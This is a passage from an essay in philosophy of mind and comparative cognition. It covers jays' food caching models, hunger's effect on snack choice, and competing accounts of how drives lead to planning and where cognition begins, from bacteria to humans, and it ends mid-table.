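The first rule can produce the result of Raby's experiment. In the model, the weight rises each minute by (1 − weight) ÷ τ, where τ (tau) is a number of minutes that sets the speed. Suppose that τ is 300 and that both rooms start with a weight of 0.2. If the bird spends three hungry mornings of two hours in the room without breakfast, the weight there grows for 360 minutes:

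- weight = 1 − 0.8 × e^(−360/300) ≈ 0.76

In the other room the bird eats, its hunger falls, and the weight stays near 0.2. When the bird gets pine nuts in the evening, it hides more of them where the weight is higher. It never calculates anything about the next morning. The second experiment works the same way, because a bird that gets only peanuts in a room stays hungry for kibble there.

Brea and colleagues also built a competing model in which the bird plans. The simulated bird keeps a record of past events, finds the stretch that best matches the present situation, and plays it forward to see how storing food might turn out. This model reproduced the experiments no better than the first. The first model reproduced the main statistical results in about half of its runs when it simulated as many birds as the real experiments had used, and in 85 to 90 per cent of runs when it simulated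 ten times as many. Brea and colleagues suggest that the experiment with Canada jays may have failed because six birds were too few.

The model shows that a bird could pass these tests without foresight. It is weaker evidence about how real jays pass them, because Brea and colleagues adjusted the settings separately for each experiment. When they used the same settings for all 28 experiments, the model could not reproduce how much the results varied. The model's first rule is also a form of compensatory caching, for which Amodio and colleagues found no good evidence in Eurasian jays. However, the rule applies only when hunger is close to its maximum, and those jays may never have been that hungry.

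Newer work has focused on the memory that planning is thought to depend on. *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory through the incidental encoding of information*, a 2024 study, tested whether jays could use details they had no reason to memorise when they first saw them. People seem to use memories of this kind to imagine the future, but a good memory for past events does not show that an animal does the same. *Remembering the “when”* describes simulations in which simple learning rules, without any need for imagination, kept track of about 20,000 hidden items at 1,000 sites, including how long ago each had been hidden.

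### Choosing next week's snack

People know that they will be hungry later, but how hungry they are now still affects what they choose for a later day. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack that would arrive a week later. The employees chose between fruit and less healthy snacks such as chocolate bars and crisps. Some chose just after lunch, when they would be full, and others late in the afternoon, when they would be hungry. Read and van Leeuwen also told them at which of these times the snack would arrive. The table gives the share who chose an unhealthy snack in each of the four groups of 50.

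| | Snack due late in the afternoon | Snack due after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 44% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

In both columns, the hungry people chose more unhealthy snacks, even though nobody was going to eat the snack for a week and present hunger should have made no difference. The psychologist George Loewenstein calls this failure to imagine one's own future state an empathy gap. It affects full people too. After a huge dinner, someone may say she will skip breakfast and then eat her usual breakfast the next morning.

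The participants did take the later time into account. Among people who were full when they chose, the share of unhealthy snacks was 30 percentage points higher if the snack was due in the late afternoon. They may have been thinking about future hunger. But Read and van Leeuwen told them a time of day and did not mention hunger, and many people may associate chocolate with the late afternoon.

When the snacks arrived, Read and van Leeuwen let everybody choose again. Depending on the group, 62 to 82 per cent of those who had picked fruit switched to something unhealthy, while hardly anyone switched the other way. Misjudged hunger cannot fully explain this. People who were full on both occasions could tell from how they already felt what they would want later, yet the share who took an unhealthy snack rose from 26 to about 70 per cent. Read and van Leeuwen think that people give extra weight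 to immediate pleasure and are more willing to impose self-control on their future selves than on their present ones.

### Hunger as an object of thought

Hunger drives a newborn to feed, though the newborn presumably has no idea of hunger. A woman who shops for food after lunch can have that idea without being hungry. She can think that she or her guests will be hungry later, and she can be wrong. Her thought about hunger is therefore descriptive, even if hunger itself amounts only to the command "eat".

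Thinking about future hunger does not have all the effects of being hungry. If the people in Amsterdam did think about how hungry they would be, the thought raised the share of unhealthy choices among those who were full from 26 to 56 per cent. But among those who were hungry when they chose, the share for the same late-afternoon snack was 78 per cent. The full people could expect to be just as hungry a week later, but they did not yet feel hungry.

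The two simulated birds differ in a similar way, although neither feels anything. In the bird that never looks ahead, being hungry in a room raises the weight for storing food there, but so does finding its stored food still fresh. A high weight is therefore sometimes a trace of hunger, but it does not stand for hunger, because either event could have produced it.

The planning bird records how hungry it was each time it was near a hiding place. When it is full and has a nut to hide, it looks up that record and is more likely to store the nut in a room where it has been very hungry. The recorded number stands for a hunger that the bird does not have now. It can also mislead the bird, for example if the experimenter starts serving breakfast in that room. Hume would hardly call a stored number an idea, because it is not a faint copy of a feeling, and the bird has no notion of itself as the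 one who will be hungry. But the bird does at least represent hunger. The 28 experiments do not settle which of the two birds a real jay is more like, and Brea and colleagues have proposed a further experiment to tell them apart.

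## Proposed orders from drive to planning

A newborn's rooting, a dog's wandering and a woman's shopping list look like successive stages from drive to planning. Several writers have proposed such sequences, but some describe the steps within one action and others describe how species changed over millions of years. A step that comes early in an action could therefore have evolved late.

### Steps within a single action

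In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues that a creature's voluntary motions first begin inwardly in imagination, by which he means the remains of earlier perceptions. In his sixth chapter, *Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions*, he explains that walking and speaking need an earlier thought of where to go, which way and what to do. He distinguishes these from "vital" motions such as the pulse, breathing and digestion, which continue throughout life without imagination.

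Hobbes's next stage is endeavour, his name for motions inside the body that are too small to see. Endeavour towards the thing that causes it is appetite or desire, and endeavour away from something is aversion. He notes that people often keep the word "appetite" for hunger and thirst. Appetites, aversions, hopes and fears about the same thing may then alternate, which he calls deliberation. The will is the last appetite or aversion before the creature acts or holds back. Hobbes says that beasts also deliberate and will, so on his account a hungry dog does both when it edges towards a bowl, backs away from a growling rival and finally darts in.

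An earlier chapter, *Of the Consequence or Train of Imaginations*, explains how desire guides thought. The desire for something brings to mind a means that has produced it before, then a means to that means, until the creature reaches something it can do now. A hungry man might think of bread, then of the baker, then of the coins in the drawer. Hobbes believes animals can do this too. He has seen only humans do the reverse, starting from a thing and imagining everything they could do with it. That takes curiosity, and he doubts a creature with only passions like hunger, thirst, lust and anger would have any. The rats' exploration of mazes without food suggests he underestimated animals' curiosity, though it doesn't show that rats imagine uses for things.

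This is an order of steps in one action, and for Hobbes a dog can go through all of them. The newborn is a problem for him because he says that the appetite for food is inborn, but also that we can imagine only what we have already sensed, at least in part. A baby rooting for its first feed therefore has an appetite but no imagined milk to start the movement. *Hobbes Leviathan chaps. VI and XI*, a set of university course notes, lists imagination and appetite as separate origins of action. On that reading appetite alone might move the newborn, but Hobbes says that imagination comes first. He comes closer to describing the newborn's case when he says that we can desire no more of things we don't know at all than "to taste and try".

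In *Logic* (1938), the American philosopher John Dewey starts with a stage that involves no thought. For Dewey, an organism is in need when it loses its balance with its surroundings. The need turns into search and exploration, which end when the balance returns. Hunger is one of his examples, and he treats it as an actual state of tension and restlessness, not just a feeling.

Dewey thinks inquiry, which develops later, takes the same form. A settled situation becomes doubtful, people investigate, and the belief they reach corresponds to the restored balance. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Dewey* says that inquiry starts with an obstacle to action, that people then test hypotheses by manipulating their surroundings, and that it ends with a readaptation that lets action continue.

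Dewey places several steps between hunger and inquiry. Eyes and other senses that work at a distance extend the search for food over time. In humans, habits give rise to recollection, which lets people plan by setting distant goals and ordering the means to them. Finally, language and custom require people to see things from other people's standpoints. Dewey says of the earlier behaviour that "to foreshadow is not to exemplify", so he doesn't think a hungry animal's search is already a simple form of reasoning.

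Dewey's main argument is that anyone who rejects supernatural intervention must expect thinking to have developed from earlier behaviour. That supports some path from animal behaviour to thought, but not specifically the one he proposes. The pattern he finds in both, losing balance and recovering it, is very loose, since a heating system fits it too. His first step also fits the drive-reduction theories of his time, and the evidence against those theories counts against it.

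### Trying an action in thought

Daniel Dennett's sequence concerns how creatures come to do the right thing. In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), he imagines four sorts of creature and names them after Charles Darwin and three later thinkers:

- *Darwinian creatures* have fixed behaviour, and natural selection removes those whose behaviour is bad.
- *Skinnerian creatures* try different actions and repeat the ones that bring reward.
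- *Popperian creatures* try actions out in an inner model of the world, and reject some before performing them.
- *Gregorian creatures* also think with tools that they get from others, above all words.

Suppose there are berries beyond a hedge and a cat behind it. Some Darwinian birds avoid hedges because they inherited the tendency, and the rest get eaten. A Skinnerian bird goes through the hedge, loses some feathers escaping the cat, and doesn't go again. A Popperian bird that has seen the cat go behind the hedge can work out that going through is dangerous and stay away.

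Each of these methods is less harmful than the one before, since selection works through deaths and trial and error leads to injuries. This is a good argument that the later methods are worth having, but it doesn't show which animals acquired them or when, or that a creature must learn by reward before it can test actions in imagination.

A Popperian creature also needs a way to tell good imagined outcomes from bad ones. Dennett suggests that the body helps, because nausea, dizziness or fear at the thought of an action is a fairly reliable sign that the action is unwise. The creature could then judge new plans partly by its old aversions. But the thought alone doesn't always produce the feeling, since Dickinson felt sick only once he could see the watermelon.

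In *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers* (2020), Andrew Corcoran, Giovanni Pezzulo and Jakob Hohwy start with the body and reach a similar last step. They describe organisms as keeping their bodies within liveable limits by using models of whatever causes the signals they receive. Simple organisms rely on feedback, and more elaborate ones also regulate in advance, as the rats with a feeding timer did. The most elaborate can detach themselves from the present and compare what would happen if they took different actions.

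This order has no separate step for learning by reward. Planning is bodily regulation extended to situations that have not occurred, which explains why much animal planning, if it exists, should concern food and water. This account fits the woman at the fish counter less well, because she is providing for her guests' bodies as well as her own. The support for this order is mostly theoretical. It is an order of complexity, because a model that can compare possible futures is more complex than one that only tracks the present, and evolution may have followed it only roughly. Hutto and Myin would also deny that the simplest organisms have models of anything.

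### When a represented goal pays

Michael Tomasello's *The Evolution of Agency* (2022) proposes a history of agency along the line of descent that leads to humans, using living animals as stand-ins for extinct ancestors. Early vertebrates, represented by lizards, already pursued goals. A lizard compares what it sees with its goal and either acts or doesn't. Early mammals, represented by squirrels among others, could imagine the results of several actions, choose between them and hold back an impulse. Great apes can also monitor their own decisions and understand causes. Humans form goals together and hold one another to shared norms.

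Tomasello thinks a new kind of unpredictability drove each change. Lizards hunt insects that move about, mammals compete with members of their own group, apes compete for scattered fruit, and humans depend on partners who may let them down. He can support the stages with experiments on living species, which is better evidence for an order than Dewey or Dennett offers. But today's lizards have been evolving for as long as squirrels have, so they may differ a good deal from the ancestors they stand in for. Scrub-jays aren't on this line, so if they plan, planning evolved more than once.

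Tomasello's lizard has a goal at the first stage. Kim Sterelny, in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), thinks that most animals manage without representing goals. David Spurrett describes Sterelny's argument in detail in *The Natural History of Desire* before criticising it.

Sterelny begins with an animal that makes one response to one cue. A cockroach runs when hair cells on its head detect a puff of air, which often comes from a striking predator. This arrangement needs few resources, but other animals can exploit it. Some predators imitate the flashes that fireflies use to find mates, and eat the fireflies that come. An animal can therefore benefit from combining several cues, as a reed-warbler does when it judges whether an egg is a cuckoo's by its size, its colour and whether a cuckoo has been near the nest. An animal can also benefit from using the same information for more than one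 response. An animal that does both has what Sterelny calls a decoupled representation, which is something like a belief.

He denies that the same argument explains preferences, by which he means motives based on represented goals. The parts of one body have nothing to gain by deceiving one another, as rival animals might, so signals of hunger and thirst should become fairly reliable. A built-in ranking can settle conflicts between drives. It is hard to see what an animal would gain by representing a drink as its goal when the sensation of thirst already gets it to the water.

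Represented goals become useful when an animal has many possible responses or faces needs that its ancestors never had. They also help with goals that have no simple sensory cue. A blog post, *Drives and Preferences* (2005), cites Sterelny's example of social status in primates. The situations that raise a monkey's rank don't all look, sound or smell alike, so a simple drive has nothing to respond to. In *Important Sources* (2013), his reading notes on the book, Spurrett takes Sterelny to be sure that primates have preferences but undecided about rats.

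The line between drives and preferences may not be this sharp. In *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, Papineau (2004) argues that four advantages Sterelny claims for preferences are each a matter of degree.

Papineau challenges the view that preferences free an animal from immediate feelings. He cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patient "Elliott", who had lost his emotional reactions to real and imagined situations. Elliott could think about an everyday choice for up to half an hour without deciding.

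The male sex drive seems to aim at impregnating a female, not just at lowering a hormone, so it seems to aim at a change in the outside world, as preferences are supposed to. This reply is weaker, because Papineau infers the aim from what the drive evolved to do, whereas Sterelny asks whether the animal represents that aim.

Simpler motives can be learned, as preferences can. An animal that regularly passes a landmark on its way to food comes to value reaching the landmark itself, until the landmark no longer leads to food.

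Last, preferences let several motives shape one action. Sparrows call others to join them at a risky feeding site, which seems to show both hunger and caution. Sterelny contrasts this with a system in which the strongest drive alone determines what the animal does. Papineau sees no reason why simpler animals should work that way. If an animal can eat and watch for predators at the same time, its drives needn't compete.

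He concludes that humans and apes can value more things than a seagull because they can represent more things, not because they have a different kind of motivation. If he is right, Sterelny's last step is mostly an extension of an earlier one.

### Hunger and thirst on a common scale

Drives compete when an animal has to choose between two places. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, argues that a fixed ranking of drives is a poor way to make this choice. If thirst always outranks hunger, a starving animal that is slightly thirsty will walk past food to get to water, even though it would gain more by eating.

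Letting the strongest drive win is better, but it can be wasteful. Suppose an animal has hunger of strength 6 and thirst of strength 5, and can reach only one of three places.

| Place | Hunger relieved | Thirst relieved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry seeds | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Juicy fruit | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Stream | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If the strongest drive takes over, the animal goes to the seeds. If the two drives add up, it goes to the fruit and does better. If a hawk near the fruit lowers its value by 3, the fruit is worth only 5 and the seeds are the best choice again. An animal can weigh hunger, thirst and danger only if it has a common scale for them. Even letting the strongest drive take over requires one, since hunger has to count as stronger or weaker than thirst.

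Spurrett adds that the scale can't be calories, because an animal may need water or time more than energy. He calls it utility, the economists' term for a general measure of value.

Some animals behave as if they had such a scale. Spurrett cites Shizgal and Conover's experiments, in which rats choosing between sugar solution and electrical brain stimulation traded one off against the other, even when one option combined both. In a brain area that controls monkeys' eye movements, cells corresponding to a target were more active before a choice when looking at that target would bring a larger reward. Later work found similar effects with social rewards as well as drinks. A purely fixed ranking of drives would not explain these results.

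He also doubts that signals inside the body are as clear as Sterelny supposes. Artificial sweeteners set off receptors that evolved for sugars. On the human nose, receptors for cold outnumber those for warmth by about eight to one, while the lips have almost none. The brain must therefore combine very uneven signals to register that the body is cold. Even an animal that knows exactly how cold it is still has to choose between shivering, huddling with others and moving somewhere warmer.

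Simpler arrangements do work in some cases. One kind of sea slug eats almost any animal matter, including other slugs' eggs. While laying its own eggs, it releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving, so it doesn't have to choose between eating them and leaving them alone.

The objection weakens Sterelny's reliance on ranked drives more than his view that represented goals come late. Spurrett uses "preference" for any state that ranks possible actions by their expected value, whether or not the animal represents a goal. He admits that if drives carry information about the strength of a need, they may already be preferences in his sense. Drive as Keramati and Gutkin define it, a single number that combines every need, would be an example of such a preference.

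Comparing strengths may not require representing value. In a tug-of-war, the rope moves toward the stronger team, though nothing in the rope stands for strength. Spurrett would accept "track" in place of "represent", as long as something in the animal performs the function. He makes a good case for a common scale but a weaker one for a new kind of representation.

In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett makes the common scale the first step. He considers whether belief-like states evolved before, after, or together with preferences, and argues that preferences could have come first. Model-free programs, which learn habits and do not plan, can find which action brings the most reward in each situation without anything like a stored belief about the world.

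These programs often get help that an animal would not. A chess program usually receives the position of every piece, so it never has to tell a bishop from a pawn by sight. Spurrett therefore adds an argument about bodies. A dog uses its legs for walking and scratching but can't do both at once, so its nervous system has to block one movement to allow the other. That choice between movements would be a natural place for differences in value to affect behaviour, even in an animal with no model of its surroundings.

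Alternatively, beliefs and preferences may both have developed from Millikan's two-sided states, which describe and direct at once. Spurrett replies that an animal with many such states would still have to choose when they directed it to make incompatible movements. In *Affording Affordances*, he makes the same point about a later version of Dennett's account, which describes animals as surrounded by possibilities for action. These arguments show only that preferences could have come first.

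### The sequences side by side

| | Begins with | Then | Ends with | Kind of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | Imagination and small inner motions | Appetite, thought of means, deliberation | Will | Steps in one action |
| Dewey | Imbalance, or need | Search, restored balance, recollection and plans | Inquiry | A pattern that develops into thought |
| Dennett | Fixed behaviour | Learning by reward, testing in imagination | Thinking with words and other tools | Ways of finding good behaviour |
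| Sterelny | Single-cue responses and ranked drives | Belief-like states | Preferences for represented goals | Evolution |
| Spurrett | Competing uses of the same body | Values on a common scale | Belief-like states | A possible evolutionary order |
| Corcoran and colleagues | Correction of present changes | Regulation in advance | Comparison of possible futures | Increasing complexity |
| Tomasello | Pursuit of goals | Choice between imagined outcomes, monitoring of one's own decisions | Shared goals and norms | The human line of descent |

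### Search without desire and planning without drives

Search can come before desire and also be part of planning, so it does not fit a single sequence in which an animal reaches each step only through the one before. *E. coli* and the roundworm search effectively, and nothing in their behaviour requires a represented outcome. A planner also searches, but among possible actions. Hobbes compares a man who goes over a set of places in his mind to a spaniel that ranges over a field until it finds a scent.

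An animal can also appear to have reached a higher step than it has. Campers in Californian parks hang their food from trees, and a comment on *Drives and Preferences* describes bears that have learned to look for the ropes and climb up to the bags. The commenter thinks the bears might do this without representing a goal. The post's author replies that he can't see how to explain such flexible behaviour without one. But the ropes could have become attractive because they used to lead to food, as Papineau's landmark did, and Dennett's second kind of creature could learn that. It would help to know whether a bear that had watched a camper empty the bag would still climb the tree.

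Whether planning requires drives depends on what we count as a drive. Planning does not require present hunger, and perhaps does not require any bodily need, but it does require something that makes one outcome better than another. The woman at the fish counter is not hungry while she plans tomorrow's dinner. A route finder in a car has no bodily needs and can work out the consequences of each turning, but the driver has to give it a destination. Elliott could describe his options but not choose among them. Spurrett points out that computer science has successful agents with no model of the world, but none with a model but no values to guide their actions.

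Elliott and the model-free programs are better evidence against a single order from drive to planning than any of the borderline animals. Elliott kept much of his ability to think about outcomes after losing most of his ability to care about them. The programs rank actions but have no model for predicting what those actions will lead to. So the ability to value outcomes or to represent the world can be present when the other is weak or missing, and an animal might develop one a long way and the other hardly at all.

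Papineau suggests calling a state belief-like if it can serve different motives. For example, an animal that sees a fruit tree might go to it for shade when hot and for fruit when hungry. A frog seems to use separate visual pathways for catching prey and for avoiding obstacles, so its visual states may not qualify. By this definition, an animal needs at least two motives before it can have belief-like states. That supports putting drives before beliefs, though partly because of how Papineau defines belief.

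Even if drives did come first, later motives need not depend on them. *Motor-Affective Psychology*, a Gifford lecture, uses the term "Atavistic Fallacy" for the assumption that early causes keep working underneath everything that develops from them. Those who commit it suppose that a human being "remains at heart a fetus or a rat". Someone may learn to cook because she is hungry and later cook for pleasure, even when she isn't hungry. The lecture also insists that people who reason and choose still have the drives and habits of the earlier steps.

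All the writers agree that planning comes after something that makes outcomes matter, whether they call it appetite, need, reward, drive or a goal. Most of them also place responding to present conditions before comparing imagined ones. Hobbes does so only for vital motions such as breathing and digestion, because he thinks imagination starts every voluntary movement.

The proposed orders differ most on when goals appear. Tomasello would say that a lizard stalking a cricket has the goal of catching it and is checking its progress. Sterelny could explain the same stalk by hunger and a few visual cues. On Hobbes's account, the lizard must have some thought of where it is going before it moves.

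## Where proto-cognition is said to end

None of these orders establishes at which step cognition begins. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) grants that evolution branches and that gradual change may seem more likely than separate stages, but he still asks whether a few especially important inventions fall into a natural order.

The question is hardest to answer for *E. coli*, which finds its way to sugar without any nerve cells. Some writers call this behavior cognition, others call it "minimal cognition" or "proto-cognition", and others think it is neither.

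### Two labels from around 2000

Lyon (2020), in *Of what is "minimal cognition" the half-baked version?*, dates the terms "minimal cognition" and "proto-cognitive" to the turn of this century. The researchers who introduced them wanted to learn about cognition from evolved behaviour, ecology and physiology. In her view, they needed new terms because cognitive science had tied the word "cognition" too closely to its original subject.

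One of the early papers, by Lengeler, Müller and di Primio in 2000, was about bacteria, but interest in microbes is much older. Lyon points out that the first American textbook of comparative psychology, *The Animal Mind* (1908), began with the amoeba.

In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith uses "proto-cognitive" for a range of activities, the clearest of which is detecting an event and reacting in ways that promote survival. Bacteria do this by swimming and by switching genes on and off to suit their surroundings. A digital camera also senses and computes, but it has no metabolism to maintain. He also mentions recent work on "surprising proto-cognitive capacities in plants".

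He expects no sharp boundary around the proto-cognitive, and thinks that a broader and a narrower concept could both be useful. Nervous systems are not an obvious upper limit, because cells in plants and sponges also affect one another's electrical properties. On his account, neurons add influence that is fast and aimed at particular cells. That makes a large difference to what a body can do, but it doesn't show that we should start using the word "cognition" there.

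Lyon objects to both labels. She finds that people elsewhere in the life sciences call a function minimal either when it is impaired or when they are discussing how it evolved. A patient with failing kidneys has minimal kidney function, and a doctor can say what normal function would be. A healthy bacterium has no such impairment. Crediting it with "minimal cognition" implies that it has a reduced version of something, but nobody has specified the full version.

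This complaint is fair, and it also applies to "proto-cognition". Godfrey-Smith says what he includes in it, but to know where it ends, we also need to know what more a process needs to count as cognition proper.

### Movement, metabolism and nerves

van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken (2006), in *Principles of Minimal Cognition*, try to say where cognition starts. They reject two earlier answers.

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela held that all living things are cognitive, because every organism keeps producing its own parts and adjusts to its surroundings without losing its organisation. Van Duijn and colleagues reply that "cognition" would then be another word for life and would no longer help explain how a rabbit differs from a carrot.

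Alvaro Moreno and his collaborators put the boundary much higher, at the nervous system. They argued that nerves carry fast signals that slower metabolic processes do not interfere with. They thought that without nerves, even a bacterium's swimming is only another modification of its metabolism. Van Duijn and colleagues answered that nervous tissue could matter only for what it does, so one would have to name that function and show that nothing else can perform it. *E. coli* has a chemical system that links its receptors to its flagella and keeps a trace of the last few seconds, so it does some of what nerves do.

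One proposal is that cognition starts with sensorimotor coordination. Two things that *E. coli* does illustrate the distinction. When glucose runs low and lactose is plentiful, the cell switches on a cluster of genes that lets it digest lactose. This adapts it to its surroundings, but only by changing its metabolic reactions. When the cell swims up a sugar gradient, it moves to a position that is better for its metabolism. On this view, the swimming is minimal cognition and the switch to lactose is metabolic adaptation.

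*E. coli* swims toward some sugar-like molecules that it cannot use as fuel. This supports this distinction, because if the swimming were only a modification of metabolism, a molecule that the cell cannot metabolise should not attract it.

A small vehicle with two light sensors can also steer towards a lamp. Van Duijn and colleagues exclude it because they require the sensing and moving to belong to a system that produces and maintains itself. Plants are harder for them to classify, because a shoot that bends towards a window changes its position by growing, and growth is clearly a metabolic process.

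Human planning, at the other end of the scale, is also difficult for the sensorimotor account. Van Duijn and colleagues hold that human thought developed out of sensorimotor coordination. That may well be true, but the woman who plans tomorrow's dinner could do it in an armchair with her eyes shut, and her planning is not itself sensorimotor coordination. It is therefore unclear whether their description of where cognition started also explains what cognition is.

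Barandiaran and Moreno kept the higher boundary in *On what makes certain dynamical systems cognitive*, also from 2006. They define cognition as a kind of self-maintenance among patterns of nervous activity that depend on one another for their stability, in an animal that moves and senses. The animal builds and preserves these patterns over its development. The body's internal regulation helps shape them, so on this definition hunger would play a part in cognition, but only in animals with nervous systems.

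### Cognition without a qualifier

Lyon drops the qualifiers "minimal" and "proto". She defines cognition by its function, as the mechanisms by which an organism senses, becomes familiar with, values and interacts with its surroundings in order to survive, grow and reproduce. In *The cognitive cell*, she credits well-studied bacteria with eight capacities: perception, valence, behaviour, memory, learning, anticipation, communication and the combining of different signals.

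Lyon gives most of these a broad and a narrow sense, as she does for memory. Motivation in the broad sense is striving whose goals are implicit in the organism's conditions of life, as in a newborn's first hunger. In the narrow sense, the goal is explicit to the creature that has it, as it is for the woman at the fish counter. Lyon counts both as cognition, so hunger does not have to become a thought of food to count as cognition.

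She likes to compare cognition to respiration. Biologists started from human breathing and followed the evidence down to chemical reactions that all organisms share. Nobody says that a bacterium, which has no lungs, only proto-respires. She thinks cognition is just as widespread because organisms also need it to stay alive.

The comparison would be more convincing if cognition had a shared chemistry of its own. Lyon points to the enzymes that pass signals along inside cells. Bacteria mostly use one family of these enzymes and humans another, but some bacteria also have the human kind. This is good evidence that signalling has a common history. But liver cells use such enzymes too, and few people would say that a liver is cognitive. Lyon can answer that she defines cognition by its function for a whole organism, but then her argument depends on that function, and the chemistry is only supporting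 evidence.

### Levin: counting wasted steps

The biologist Michael Levin and his colleagues extend cognition to cells and tissues inside a body, and would accept the liver as a case. Their work belongs to a research programme that *Reframing cognition* (2021) calls "basal cognition". In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin try to replace arguments about the word "cognition" with a measurement. They borrow William James's definition of intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means, and treat whatever an organism does as a search through possible states.

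Their measure, *K*, compares the organism with a blind searcher that wanders at random through the same possibilities:

- *K* = log₁₀(cost of the blind search ÷ cost of the organism's search)

A *K* of 0 means the organism does no better than chance, and each additional unit means it is ten times as efficient.

They first apply it to an amoeba that crawls towards a chemical signal about ten cell lengths away. An amoeba wandering at random would take about 15,000 to 20,000 seconds to get there, while real amoebas take about 100. This makes them 150 to 200 times as efficient as a random search, so *K* is about 2.2 to 2.3.

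The second case is a flatworm. In barium chloride, most of these worms lose their heads within three days, but by day 37 they have grown new ones that tolerate the barium. Some 2,700 gene transcripts have become either more active or less active in the new heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm had to find the right combination of ten transcripts, and that 100,000 stem cells each try one combination every 30 hours. Under these assumptions, a blind search would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ years, which gives a *K* of about 21.

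The figure of ten genes is an assumption, however, and the result depends almost entirely on it. Only the first row below is the paper's own calculation, and the other two repeat it with fewer genes.

| Genes that must change together | Time for the blind search | *K* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ years | 21 |
| 5 | 41 million years | 8.6 |
| 2 | 46 days | 0.1 |

If two genes were enough, the worm would do hardly better than chance. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that *K* is only as good as the blind search used for comparison, and they consider their assumptions conservative. They want researchers to state such choices openly so that others can dispute them. That is a sensible aim, but the worm's 21 is not yet a measurement, while the amoeba's 2 roughly is.

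Even with a secure value of *K*, we could not tell where cognition starts. A marble released in a bowl reaches the bottom much sooner than a marble moving at random. To exclude it, Chis-Ciure and Levin have to say that a marble has no goals or standards of its own. This requirement then separates the living from the non-living, and *K* only ranks the systems that meet it. They concede that *K* does not amount to cognition in the demanding sense their critics intend.

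Chis-Ciure and Levin have a separate answer to those critics, also from flatworms. An experimenter can alter the electrical pattern across a worm's body while the worm still looks normal, with one head. If the experimenter then cuts the worm, the middle piece grows two heads. Chis-Ciure and Levin take the pattern to represent a body that does not exist yet.

The result is striking, but the pattern isn't false while the worm has one head, so it is more like the shopping list than the map. At most, the pattern has directive content, and one could still ask whether it has any content at all, as with the heart and its beat.

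### Agency without cognition

The philosopher Fermín Fulda argued in 2017 that this debate rests on a mistaken assumption that only a thinking thing can be an agent, which forces a choice between calling a bacterium a mere machine and calling it a thinker. He finds a bacterium too adaptive to be a machine, but it lacks the open-ended responsiveness to rational norms that he expects of a cognitive agent. He therefore defines an agent as a system that can respond to affordances, the opportunities for action that its surroundings offer.

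This fits a newborn's first hunger rather well. We can say that the baby is looking for the breast, and that the looking is something the baby does, without assuming the baby has any thought of milk.

It is less clear where Fulda's agents begin to think. The rats that pressed less for pellets after the pellets had made them ill were responding to something like a reason. But full rats kept pressing until they had eaten the pellets in that state. It is hard to say whether the rats' behavior is open-ended enough to count as thinking.

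### Content that does some explaining

In 2013, Fred Adams and Rebecca Garrison set a stricter condition, that a system is cognitive only if it has states with content and behaves as it does because of that content. A thermostat's metal strip and a bacterium's receptor both fail this condition, because physics or chemistry explains their behaviour without any appeal to content.

Adams developed the argument in a 2018 paper, which Sims quotes at length in *A Continuum of Intentionality*. His example is a room that is getting warmer. Someone who feels the warmth also senses the rising average energy of the air molecules, because the two are the same thing. But she can *think* that the room is getting warmer without thinking anything about molecules. Thought presents its object in a particular way, and Adams holds that sensing does not. He concludes that people who ascribe cognition to bacteria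 and plants are no longer talking about cognition.

Adams's condition raises Stich's problem about Fido again. If a cognitive state must present the bone *as* a bone, or as something else definite, we have to be able to say what the dog takes it for. The condition may therefore exclude many animals along with the bacteria, unless Adams would accept coarse concepts of the kind Carruthers allows.

Adams also appeals to what cognitive scientists study, but Sims thinks this fails. Cognitive scientists have spent decades studying skills that need no concepts. A baseball fielder, for example, can catch a high ball by running so that the ball stays steady in his field of view. If Adams replied that such research isn't about cognition, he would be using his own definition to choose which cognitive scientists to listen to, so he couldn't also cite them in support of it.

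Sims is right about this, which removes one of Adams's reasons but doesn't show whether the fielder has anything important in common with a bacterium.

### How far ahead

Sims thinks that they do have something in common. He agrees with Adams that cognition requires intentionality, or aboutness, but denies that aboutness requires concepts. At the weak end of his continuum, the activity inside an organism is directed at a condition that it has not met yet. This happens when:

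1. one condition, A, regularly comes before another, B;
2. the organism, or its ancestors by natural selection, has learned this;
3. on detecting A, the organism prepares for B before B arrives;
4. the preparation costs it something now and protects its stability later.

Three examples of anticipation count as proto-cognition. *E. coli* reduces its oxygen-based respiration before the oxygen runs out. Slime moulds anticipate dry spells that come at regular intervals. The common purslane, a garden weed, grows away from neighbours that will later compete with it for light. Simple reflexes do not count, because they only respond to what is already there. According to Sims, robots do not count either, because nothing matters to a robot as a whole in the way that staying alive matters to an organism.

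The further ahead a state is directed, the further along the continuum it is. The strong end consists of thoughts that involve concepts, and a creature can use these concepts even when nothing around it prompts them.

On this view, hunger at mealtimes may count as cognition. In the rats that had learned to eat within four hours, ghrelin rose for two hours before the food arrived. If that rise prepares the rat for a meal, it seems to meet all four conditions, whether or not the rat thinks of food. Shivering in an animal that is already cold would not meet them.

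But the line between preparing and reacting is hard to draw. When Sterelny's cockroach runs from a puff of air, the puff is A, the predator's strike is B, the link between them was learned through natural selection, and running uses energy. So the cockroach counts as preparing, although its run is a very clear example of a reflex. Sims adds that weakly intentional behaviour is more flexible than a reflex, but he grants that reflexes vary with the animal's condition.

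Distance into the future is also an odd measure of complexity, because it can rank a tree above a rat. A tree that sheds its leaves as the days shorten prepares for frost weeks away, while a rat pressing a lever expects a pellet in a second or two. Sims says that distance is only one of several measures, and that a full account would also consider others, such as how a creature can combine its representations. The rat would presumably rank higher on that measure.

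### The cases and the boundaries

The table applies each criterion to the bacterium climbing a sugar gradient, the newborn's first search for the breast, the rat at its lever, the woman buying fish, and plants. Several entries are inferences, because few of these writers discuss all five cases.

| Criterion | Bacterium | Newborn | Rat | Woman | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
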